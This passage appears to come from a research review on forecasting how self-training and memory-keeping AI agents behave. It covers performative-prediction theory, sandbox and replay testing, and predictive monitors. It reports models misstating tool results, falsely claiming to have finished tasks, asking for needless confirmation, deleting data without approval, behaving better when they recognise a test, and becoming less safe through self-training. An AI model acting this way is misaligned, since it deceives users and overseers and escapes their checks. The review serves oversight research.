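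They used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the original models refused or answered safely, and cues such as the single word "Excellent". The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from a separate benchmark, SORRY-Bench. In the second column the training texts came from the teacher, and in the third from the student.

| Model | Before training | After, teacher's texts | After, student's texts |
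|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 97% | 47–57% |
| Phi-4 14B | 26% | 94% | 47–57% |

The last column gives the range across the two models. All these figures come from the stage of training with the highest scores on a held-out set of questions, so they are closer to the worst point than to the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues averaged them over three runs.

Compliance also rose, to as much as 64% for Qwen3 14B, when a simulated user gave positive feedback and explicitly accepted refusals. But the cue "Do not help with my request" left compliance about the same or lowered it. Harmless prompts caused the problem when the researchers selected them for that purpose, but not when they were chosen at random. In the Qwen3 family, the increase grew with model size, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

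This probably happens because the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of a reply, where refusals usually begin, and each round of training amplifies the change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, reading the initial training data would not reveal the problem, because every answer in it is safe. A tester would have to train the model for several rounds and then test it, and the result for one cue would poorly predict the result for another.

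### Self-training that preserves or improves safety

Some researchers regard the loss of safety as inevitable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that no group of agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe. Their argument starts from a theorem about information. If each generation learns only from the last, then

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ),

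where π\* is the ideal, safe distribution of outputs, Θₜ is the state of the agents at generation t, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. An isolated loop therefore cannot gain information about what people consider safe. But the inequality also allows the amount to stay the same, so it doesn't prove by itself that safety must decline. Nor does it apply to a loop that receives corrections from outside.

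Such a correction can come from a written specification of how the model should behave, which *SIGMA* (2026), from Apple, has a model use to generate its own training data. The training uses only single-turn chats about ethical dilemmas, yet the model also became safer when acting as an agent over many turns, and it kept its general abilities. Its harmfulness score on the AgentHarm benchmark fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and its score on a test of agentic misalignment from 79.1 to 3.8. Self-training can therefore improve safety when safety is part of what the training rewards.

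Another approach is to keep part of the original model as a reference. Liu and colleagues identified the internal features that contribute most to refusals, fewer than 2% of the total, and penalised training for changing them. Refusals of harmful requests then stayed above 95%, and performance improved about as much as without the penalty. Refusals also stayed above 95% in a test of larger models and up to 5,000 steps. The model may still be more cautious than users want, since Liu and colleagues report only that refusals of harmless requests stayed below 18%. They also give two different strengths for the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, and in their tests on Llama a strength of 0.5 kept refusals of harmful requests at only about 90%. A developer would therefore have to find the right setting by running the loop.

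## When is a feedback loop predictable after all?

A thermostat's output affects its next reading, but the room's temperature is still easy to predict, because a room that starts at 10 degrees and one that starts at 25 both end up near the 20 degrees set on the dial. Feedback makes forecasting hard when it preserves or enlarges the differences between copies of a system. When it shrinks them, a forecaster can predict where a copy will end up without knowing its history.

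### Contraction

Suppose two copies of a system are in states z and z′ and receive the same inputs. The update rule F is a contraction if some number q below 1 satisfies

distance(F(z), F(z′)) ≤ q × distance(z, z′)

for every pair of states. After t updates, the distance is at most qᵗ times what it was at the start. With q = 0.5, ten updates shrink any difference about a thousandfold. With q = 0.99, halving a difference can take 69 updates. If the rule itself never changes, Banach's fixed-point theorem adds that exactly one state stays the same under F and that every starting point leads to it. A contraction therefore cannot have several attractors.

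The world around an agent changes, so its copies may never settle, but the effect of their starting points still fades. Hardt (2026) proves this in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* for retrained models whose data also shift for outside reasons. Two models with different starting points approach each other at the rate qᵗ, even if neither settles. A forecaster still has to anticipate the outside changes, but doesn't need to know each copy's history.

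For an agent that acts at random, the distance has to be between probabilities. In the conversations that Simhi and colleagues studied, q was 0.57 per turn for refusals. In the earlier example of agents that tip into a bad state, q is 0.995 − r, where r is the chance of recovery per session. If r is 5%, the influence of the starting state halves in about 12 sessions.

### Models that change their own data

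In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked when retraining behaves this well. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the result.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of the data that arise while that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on an example z. Each round of retraining finds the best fit to the data that the previous model influenced:

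θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₜ).

A model is stable if no other model fits the data it produces better, so retraining returns the same model. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. A developer can check stability by deploying only that model and retraining it. Checking optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

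Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with biased coins, each marked X = +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so the prediction shifts the odds. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.27, and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. For a coin marked +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 77%, which is also the true probability. The optimal model predicts 90% when the true probability is 80%, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because overstating the coins' bias increases that bias and makes the flips easier to predict.

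### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point from any start if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, their data distributions differ by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other.
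- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply it must rise as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

The proof shows that retraining is a contraction. A unit change in the model shifts the data by at most ε, which shifts the next fitted model by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, it serves as the contraction factor q.

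The simplest case has a single parameter θ and outcomes that average 1 + εθ. The loss is the squared error (y − θ)², for which β equals γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1 (or −1 < ε < 1 if predictions can also discourage what they predict). Retraining sets θ to the latest average:

θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ.

| ε | First five values of θ | Stable point | Does retraining approach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.67 | Yes |
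| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | 10 | Yes, slowly |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | No |
| 1.1 | 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | −10 | No, it moves away |

Suppose ε = 0.5. Before release, outcomes average 1, so the developer fits θ = 1, and the model passes a test on similar data. Once the model is in use, outcomes average 1.5. Retraining then moves θ towards 2, twice its value at release. The test was a poor guide to this end point, but anyone who knew ε could have calculated the end point before release as 1/(1 − ε).

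A developer who doesn't know ε can calculate it from two consecutive updates, as Hardt shows for models of this kind. The first two steps above are 1 and 0.5, and dividing the second by the first gives an ε of 0.5. The method works even if the loop diverges, but near the threshold a small error in ε causes a large error in the predicted stable point. An estimate of ε between 0.88 and 0.92 puts that point anywhere from 8.3 to 12.5. The method also fails if the world's response changes between updates, because the ratio then mixes that change with the feedback.

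A diverging loop is still predictable at first. With ε = 1.1, θ reaches about 15.9 after ten rounds, and an error in the starting value grows only 2.6-fold. The forecast fails later, when θ grows so large that the straight-line formula no longer applies.

The developer can also make such a loop converge. Hardt adds a penalty δθ² to the loss, which divides every new fit by 1 + δ. With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, θ approaches 2.5 from any starting value. The model is then predictable but inaccurate, because outcomes average 3.75 when θ is 2.5.

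Hardt argues that the ranking of items can survive such distortion. If a platform's ranking determines 90% of clicks and quality only 10%, repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality. This requires the feedback to be equally strong for every item. When it isn't, Hardt's formula divides each item's quality term by one minus its feedback strength. An item with a quality term of 0.10 and a feedback strength of 0.5 ends at 0.20, while a worse item with a quality term of 0.08 and a feedback strength of 0.8 ends at 0.40.

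The condition ε < γ/β ensures that retraining converges even in the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues construct examples in which retraining fails when any one assumption is violated, but many loops that don't meet the condition still converge. They simulated a bank scoring 18,357 loan applicants, who changed features such as their number of open credit lines in response to the model. Retraining converged for small values of ε and diverged for large ones, although only the smallest value, 0.01, met the condition. A formula generated the applicants' responses, so the simulation tests the mathematics but not how people behave.

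### When the world remembers

In this theory, the data depend only on the model now in use. Real borrowers and users also react to earlier models. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next distribution of data depend on both the previous distribution and the current model. The data must now settle along with the model, and the condition becomes stricter:

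ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

In this version, ε limits the influence of both the previous data and the model. If ε is below 1 and the developer never retrains the model, the data settle into one distribution whatever their history. A frozen model in a world that responds to it can therefore be predictable in the long run, even if the data from its first week look quite different from the data it eventually produces.

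Brown and colleagues vary the earlier example to show the effect of retraining. Each new outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome, and retraining sets θ equal to d. Each round therefore multiplies differences by 2ε. At ε = 0.6, dependence on d alone would multiply differences by 0.6 per round, as would dependence on θ alone, so either would shrink them. Together they enlarge differences by a factor of 1.2. Waiting for the data to settle before each retraining enlarges them more in this example, by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, per retraining.

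A slow response is less of a problem than one would expect from these figures. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β, when several groups react to the same model with different delays. In their version of the loan simulation with three such groups, retraining converged even at ε = 25.

### A guarantee that assumes nothing about the response

All these conditions limit how strongly the data may respond. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove that limit by asking for less. They consider a learner that updates its model every round, while the data in each round may depend in any way at all on the whole sequence of models so far. The learner's regret, R, is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. Some learning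 methods keep R/T shrinking towards zero on any sequence of data. For these methods, Farina and Perdomo prove that, in expectation,

average loss of the models used ≤ average loss of the best fixed model on the same data + R/T.

They call such a sequence of models performatively stable because no single model, kept throughout, would have done better on the data that arose.

One of their examples shows how little this can mean for a forecaster. The outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 whenever it is higher, so no stable point exists. A model that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on all past outcomes instead, its predictions run 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and converge to 1/2. No fixed prediction has a meaningfully lower squared error on the same record, yet the outcomes keep alternating and every prediction is wrong by about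 1/2.

The theorem therefore rules out one kind of runaway loop, in which a developer keeps retraining but still does worse on average than a single fixed model would have done on the same data. It doesn't guarantee that the models converge, that the data settle or that the loss is low. It also doesn't compare the data that arose with the data a different model would have produced.

### Stable does not mean unique or safe

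If the data respond strongly to a model's predictions, a loop can have several stable points. Suppose a bank charges a high interest rate whenever its model predicts a default risk above 1/2, and everyone charged that rate defaults while everyone else repays. Predictions of 0 and 1 are then both stable and perfectly accurate, so a monitor that checked only accuracy would rate them equally. If 40% of past borrowers defaulted, the first model predicts 0.4, everyone repays, and the loop settles at 0. If 60% defaulted, it settles at 1.

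A stable point can even have the highest loss, as Farina and Perdomo note. Suppose outcomes always average zero, but their variance is 4 − 3θ², where θ is the prediction and lies between −1 and 1. Retraining always returns to θ = 0, where the average squared error is 4, although it would be 2 at θ = 1.

Weak feedback limits the gap between stable and optimal points. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. But "optimal" here refers only to the loss that training minimises. In the self-training experiments of Shao and colleagues, models became less safe as they improved at mathematics, so a loop could converge to a model that scores well but is dangerous.

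### Which conditions do language-model agents meet?

Composer, the coding model that Cursor retrains on users' responses every few hours, comes closest to fitting the theory. The basic theorem requires a loss that is convex in the model's weights, though, and Composer's isn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gets around part of this problem by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. Hardt also works with predictions, and a language model's usual training loss has a single best set of predictions. But Hardt assumes that every round of training reaches them, and a short round that starts from the previous weights may not. Farina and Perdomo's theorem doesn't solve the problem either, because the learning methods they apply it to have proven regret bounds only for convex losses.

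Users may also change with the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies loops in which a model's outputs shape what people prefer, and those preferences determine which outputs the model trains on. Such a loop has the kind of memory that made Brown and colleagues' condition stricter.

The assumption of a weak and smooth response is harder to defend. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call it "patently false in practice", since people often act on thresholds, as when a doctor treats every patient above a certain risk. Users of agents do the same when they accept or reject an edit. Averaging over many users can smooth some of these jumps. If a slightly worse edit raises the share of users who reject it from 20% to 21%, the pooled data barely change, even though some users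 switched from accepting to rejecting. A loop that pools data from thousands of users could therefore be predictable even when a loop with a single user is not.

An agent that only writes notes isn't minimising any loss, so the theorems about retraining don't apply to it. Its predictability depends on whether its own update rule is a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the differences between possible memory states. A useful memory has to preserve some of those differences. An agent that forgot everything would be easy to predict, but it would lose useful facts, such as that the team uses pnpm. Ideally, differences in what agents know about their users would last, while differences in how readily they refuse a dangerous request or ask before deleting data would fade. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, permission for one chore made agents reckless in later tasks, which shows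 that current designs don't reliably preserve the first kind of difference while removing the second.

There is little direct evidence on whether text loops contract, meaning that different starting points converge. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a model with 8 billion parameters rewrite a sentence about music 50 times. When the instruction was to make the sentence more fluent without changing its meaning, successive versions stayed close, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.95. When the instruction was to summarise the text and negate its main idea, the scores mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 and the text never settled. Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether a loop contracts, but both loops began with the same sentence, so the experiment did not test whether different starting points converge. The fluency loop would presumably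 turn a sentence about football into another sentence about football, so it probably has a different end point for each meaning.

To find out whether an agent's loop contracts, a developer would have to measure how differences between copies in the behaviour that matters change from session to session. Suppose copies with a risky history act unsafely 40 percentage points more often than fresh instances, then 30 points more often a session later, and 22.5 points after that. Each gap is 0.75 times the previous one, and if that pattern held, the gap would fall below 0.1 points within another 20 sessions. The developer would also need to know how strongly the agent affects users' messages, and to measure this effect together with that of the agent's memory. A developer who tested the agent's memory with scripted users, and then users' reactions to a frozen agent, could find that each loop contracts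 on its own and miss that the combination diverges.

Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify such assumptions about the world in practice, and they advise reading their theorems as conditional statements. Rare events make verification especially hard. In the tipping example without recovery, there is a 22% chance that 100 copies, run for three sessions each, produce no bad note among them. In that case the developer would measure a quick contraction, even though the difference between a copy with a bad note and one without fades by only 0.5% per session.

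## Can whole histories be tested before release?

A developer could improve the odds of catching a rare bad note by running more copies of an agent for longer. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose doing this systematically before release, in what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. Many copies of the agent start in the same state, and each works through a long series of simulated sessions. At regular intervals, the tester pauses learning and tests what each copy can do and what it tends to do. If the agent keeps notes, the tester can duplicate each copy, test the duplicate and delete it, so that the test doesn't become part of the original copy's history.

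Testers can script some inputs to put many copies of the agent through the same conditions or to plan an attack. Other inputs can come from simulated users who react to the agent, or from the agent's own choices, such as which file to open next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, a simulated person or the agent's review of its own work.

The runs show which behaviours the copies reach and how often. In an invented example, after 200 sessions, 270 of 300 copies of a coding assistant might still ask before deleting data, 25 might ask only sometimes, and 5 might never ask. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want to use these runs to train monitors that forecast how a deployed copy's behaviour will change. They prefer this approach because no developer can fully test every user's copy each time it learns something.

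### Why finding a danger is easier than ruling it out

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that if tiny differences between copies grow, a simulated history may reveal little about any particular deployed copy. Averages over many copies may still be predictable, as with the doubling rule. The second is that an agent may have several attractors. If every simulated copy starts in the same basin, the runs give no information about the other basins.

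Both obstacles make it easier to find a danger than to rule one out. A single run that ends in dangerous behaviour proves that the agent can reach it. To prove that no such run exists, the tester would have to know what the agent does from every possible state and after every sequence of inputs. Even if all the copies in the sandbox stay safe, a rare series of events may still lead the agent to behave dangerously.

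The tester can, however, put an upper bound on how often a danger arises among users like those in the sandbox. This bound doesn't cover attackers, who look for the rare inputs that the sandbox missed. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the bad behaviour may last long after the attack ends.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also respond to the objection that filters on an agent's outputs already provide enough protection. They argue that filters can miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. The hidden faults in *The Memory Trap* support this reply, because most of the altered software tests looked like ordinary ones. Another objection is that red-teaming already shows what a model might do. They answer that red-teaming doesn't account for what a particular copy will experience. Red-teaming and sandbox testing differ partly in degree, since a red-teamer who loads 200 sessions of notes before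 each test is close to running a sandbox.

Researchers can fully test simpler learning systems after each new task, but this is impractical for a general-purpose agent that learns separately for each user. Users also build their own agents around a model, and no developer can test those in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept these limits and regard their method as part of what such agents need. The most pessimistic view is that no general-purpose agent that keeps learning can avoid both sensitivity and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle the matter. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what developers should do if the pessimistic view is correct.

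### Separating chance, order and hysteresis

A tester can compare groups of copies to find out how often their behaviour goes wrong and why it differs. All copies in each comparison start in the same state.

| Comparison | Same for all copies | Different | What a lasting difference reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Events and their order | Random choices of tokens | Randomness that the loop preserves |
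| Order | Set of events | Order of the events | Path dependence |
| Reversal | Conditions at the time of the test | Whether a condition was raised and then lowered | Hysteresis |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a coding assistant will stop asking for confirmation. The tester gives 20 copies the same 200 sessions with different random seeds, then tests each copy on 100 risky tasks. If every copy had the same 10% chance of acting without asking, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A standard deviation of 15 points would show that the copies had developed different tendencies. If that spread persists through later sessions, chance alone has produced path dependence, but if it shrinks, the effects of early random differences are fading.

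The tester also needs the spread between seeds to judge the effect of order. Suppose another 20 copies go through the same sessions in a different order. If the spread within each group is 15 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 5 points, so only an order effect of about 10 points or more would stand out from chance variation. Both groups should finish with the same block of sessions. Otherwise the tester could mistake a passing effect of the last few events for a lasting effect of order.

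To look for hysteresis, the tester gradually raises the share of simulated users who tell the agent to stop asking, from none to half, and then lowers it back to none. Other copies of the agent run for the same number of sessions without any such users, because an agent may change just from running longer. Repeating the experiment more slowly helps distinguish hysteresis from lag.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, compared training orders and seeds for software that plans a car's path. Their benchmark, ContinualDrive, retrains two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded driving scenes, one group after another. They tried four training methods on each planner, with two seeds in the main order and one in the reverse order, for 24 runs in total. The study shows how the order of updates matters, but the planners learned from records of human driving,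 not from their own output.

Li and colleagues ranked the four methods by their final results and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. For PlanTF, agreement was 0.95 between the two seeds but only 0.41 between the main order and its reverse. For Diffusion Planner, it was 0.84 between seeds and −0.03 between orders. Comparing only two seeds may underestimate the variation due to chance, but in these runs the order clearly affected the rankings more than the seed did.

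Much of the order effect in Diffusion Planner came from one group of scenes, labelled "stationary". With a method that trains only small added layers and leaves the rest of the network fixed, training on this group added about 8 to 10 metres to the planner's average error on the other six groups, whether it came first, fourth or last. Training on the next group reversed most of that increase. The planner's score in simulated driving, which was 0.82 before retraining, therefore ended at 0.32 when the stationary group came last and at 0.78 when it came first. Ending every order with the same block of training would have shown how much of this difference lasted, and testing after every group would have revealed the increase in error in any order.

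A test can also miss most of a loss if its baseline is measured after the loss has occurred. Over PlanTF's 12 runs, the average score in simulated driving fell by 0.135 from its level before retraining. A standard measure of forgetting showed a fall of only 0.007, because it compares the final score on each group with the score just after training on that group. Someone testing an agent's history should likewise compare each copy with a fresh instance as well as with its previous checkpoint.

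### How many histories are enough?

If an outcome occurs in 1% of trajectories, the chance that it occurs in none of n independent trajectories is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. At 200 sessions per trajectory, that is 59,800 sessions. The table gives the same calculation for other frequencies.

| Share of trajectories with the outcome | Trajectories for a 95% chance of at least one case | Sessions |
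|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,991,200 |

A few long runs will usually reveal a common outcome. In the tipping example without recovery, 63% of copies enter the bad state within 200 sessions, so if a tester runs three copies for that long, there is a 95% chance that at least one will enter it. If the tester then gives each copy 100 tasks, a copy in the bad state will almost certainly fail some of them. These 600 sessions and 300 tasks would reveal a problem that 1,000 sessions with fresh copies missed.

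But a single case may not be enough for anyone to notice a new kind of problem. In planning their audit of ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that it would catch any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten cases of an outcome that occurs in 1% of trajectories, testers would need almost 1,600 trajectories, or more than 300,000 sessions. They would also need to test the copies along the way. Giving each of 299 copies 100 tasks at ten points in its history adds 299,000 tasks, five times the number of sessions those copies run.

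Testing more events within each history doesn't make up for testing few histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of dots, always-on agents that handle recurring work across email, Slack and other services. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks, and no attack succeeded. If the 16,600 attacks were independent, the success rate per attack would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But an agent that fell for one attack might be more likely to fall for others in the same run. If we count whole runs instead, the result shows only that fewer than about 3% of runs would contain a successful attack, with the same confidence.

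A tester can find more cases in the same number of sessions by duplicating copies of the agent that have already moved towards the outcome. Suppose one copy in ten saves a note granting sweeping permission, and one in ten of those later deletes data without asking. The tester can run copies until ten have saved such a note, continue each of the ten many times with different seeds, and multiply the two rates to estimate how often both happen. This helps only if the warning sign, here the saved note, predicts the outcome. In *The Memory Trap*, how broad a note looked hardly predicted whether an agent acted unsafely.

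The developer can also shorten the histories that need testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest gated adaptation, which keeps an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period over which predictions are reliable. If each copy returned to its released state after 50 sessions, testing 299 full trajectories would take only 14,950 sessions, but users would lose whatever their copy had learned at each reset.

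### Replay tests

A replay test uses recorded interactions with real users instead of invented users. The agent responds to the recordings, but its answers cannot change what comes next. The best-documented example is OpenAI's method, in which a new model writes the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations. The table compares some of Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates they later observed, in cases per 100,000 replies.

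| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
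| Encouraging unhealthy dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The researchers fixed these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the outcomes. They predicted the threefold rise in false statements about tools almost exactly, but they forecast a fall in the rate of invented facts, which rose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The method is unreliable for behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

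The forecast for unhealthy dependence was three times too low. Such dependence might develop as a user and a model respond to each other, but the missing feedback may not explain the error, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. For ordinary chat, a replay test may therefore lose little accuracy by leaving out the user's reaction.

Williams and colleagues also found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Even so, a forecast that is right for one week can be wrong for another.

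Testers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations. Predictions based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI cautions that the chats people volunteered for WildChat may not represent more sensitive uses.

Replay becomes less realistic as the history gets longer. Suppose a tester replays 200 recorded sessions with one customer, and in the tenth the original agent granted a refund. If the new agent refuses, the customer's next message still thanks it for the money. The new agent then has a record of a refusal followed by thanks, and the agent may save a lesson from that exchange. After many such mismatches, the tester is examining a history that could not occur in use.

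### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the agent's outputs determine its next inputs, as they would in use. Testing an agent that uses tools soon requires this, because a recording has no result for a command that the earlier agent never ran. Running the command on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. When this simulator had little information, another model mistook its results for the real ones in only 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original recording, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judging model could not tell the difference. The original recording helps less when the new model's actions differ greatly from the recorded ones.

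OpenAI used this method to simulate GPT-6 Astra at work in Codex. The model seriously misbehaved in 34 of 54,218 tasks, for example by deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of this recognition in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Each simulation covered only the last turn of a conversation, so it included the agent's reactions to its own tool calls but not the user's reactions to the agent.

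ContinualDrive shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ for the same system. In its replay test, a planner sees a recorded scene and proposes a path, and the error is the average distance between that path and the human driver's. In its closed-loop test, the planner drives for 20 simulated seconds, so each decision changes where the car is at the next decision. Li and colleagues ran this test both with traffic that followed the recording and with vehicles that reacted to the car.

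Retraining improved PlanTF's replay error in 6 of its 12 runs but lowered its closed-loop score in all 12. After one run in the reverse order, for example, the average replay error had improved from 3.56 to 3.37 metres, while the closed-loop driving score had dropped from 0.53 to 0.36. The main test used only 56 scenes from the seven groups, so many of the drops in single runs could be due to chance, but the average drop over the 12 runs was too large for that. One update had the opposite effect, increasing PlanTF's replay error on the other groups by 1.56 metres while raising its closed-loop score on them by 0.226.

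The replay test still ranked the PlanTF runs in much the same order as the closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and it flagged the runs in which Diffusion Planner collapsed. Li and colleagues recommend using it to detect collapses and using the closed-loop test to judge whether an update is an improvement. For an agent with memory, a replay test that takes little compute could similarly screen out bad versions before the tester runs long closed-loop histories.

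### How realistic are simulated users?

In closed-loop tests of customer-service agents, language models usually play the customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this practice on 165 tasks from τ-bench. It compared 451 people with 31 models in the customer role, while the agent stayed the same.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulated customers were easier to deal with. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at the start and to politely try another approach when something went wrong, whereas a person might complain.

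An agent's success rate in testing also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found differences of up to 9 percentage points. The agent's success rate was lower on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones with simulated users than with people in four countries. Simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

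Over a long history, such differences can add up, because the agent learns from its users. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, users' impatient remarks led to the notes that made agents reckless. If simulated users rarely lose patience, few of these notes will appear in the sandbox, and tests there will underestimate the danger. Ratings could cause a similar error. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations in Zhou and colleagues' study, its overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. An agent that learns from ratings, like the one that began to favour refunds, would therefore learn different things in the sandbox than in use.

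Better instructions may not fix this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. Even a small set of whole histories would require many human conversations. Their study collected 495, three for each of 165 tasks, which would fill fewer than three histories of 200 sessions.

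### Testing persistent agents

OpenAI's tests of dots include a short version of a history test. Each episode consists of a first task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, all in the same persistent environment. The agent's permissions often change between tasks without the user saying so, and the agent has to infer the changes from business records and earlier decisions. No episode had severe consequences. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of the shorter episodes and 19.7% of the longer ones.

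Part of this rise occurs because the longer episodes have more tasks in which something can go wrong. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The remaining difference could come from accumulated history, harder combinations of tasks or chance. To find out, a tester could run the final task with and without the agent's memory of the earlier ones.

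OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra a clock, the ability to wait, and simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year. The model kept trying to get around an explicit warning in 17.2% of runs with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest. This shows how the model behaves when it has time to spare, but a one-year budget does not give an agent a year's worth of notes, and OpenAI points out that the model spent less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting. A test of a year's experience would still have to generate that experience session by session.

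## What can be done after release, and what do the rules require?

Once customers use an agent, they generate the long histories that take so much compute to simulate. A developer can learn from these histories and also restrict what each copy of the agent learns.

### Forecasting what a copy will do

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a predictive monitor that forecasts a copy's later behaviour from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. For example, it might give the probability that, 20 sessions from now, a coding assistant will be deleting data without asking. Each training example would combine a state from a sandbox history, the inputs that followed and the behaviour that testers then measured. The monitor should also report its uncertainty, and warn when a copy is becoming harder to predict or when an attacker may be steering it.

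No one has yet shown that such a monitor works over months of use. The nearest results concern much shorter forecasts. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models called Behavior Forecasters. A forecaster starts as a copy of a reasoning model and reads the question, reasoning and answer from one finished run. It then predicts either how likely the model is to repeat its answer in another run, or how much less likely that answer becomes if part of the question is missing. To get the true values for training, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version.

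The table gives the rank correlation between forecasts and results for Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. For comparison, two much larger models read the same runs without special training.

| Forecast | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repeating the answer | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Effect of removing part of the question | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

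The forecasters did this with less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computation. So a record can contain information about future behaviour that a capable reader misses. This is encouraging for predicting agents with memory, because *The Memory Trap* found that reading an agent's notes was a poor guide to its behaviour.

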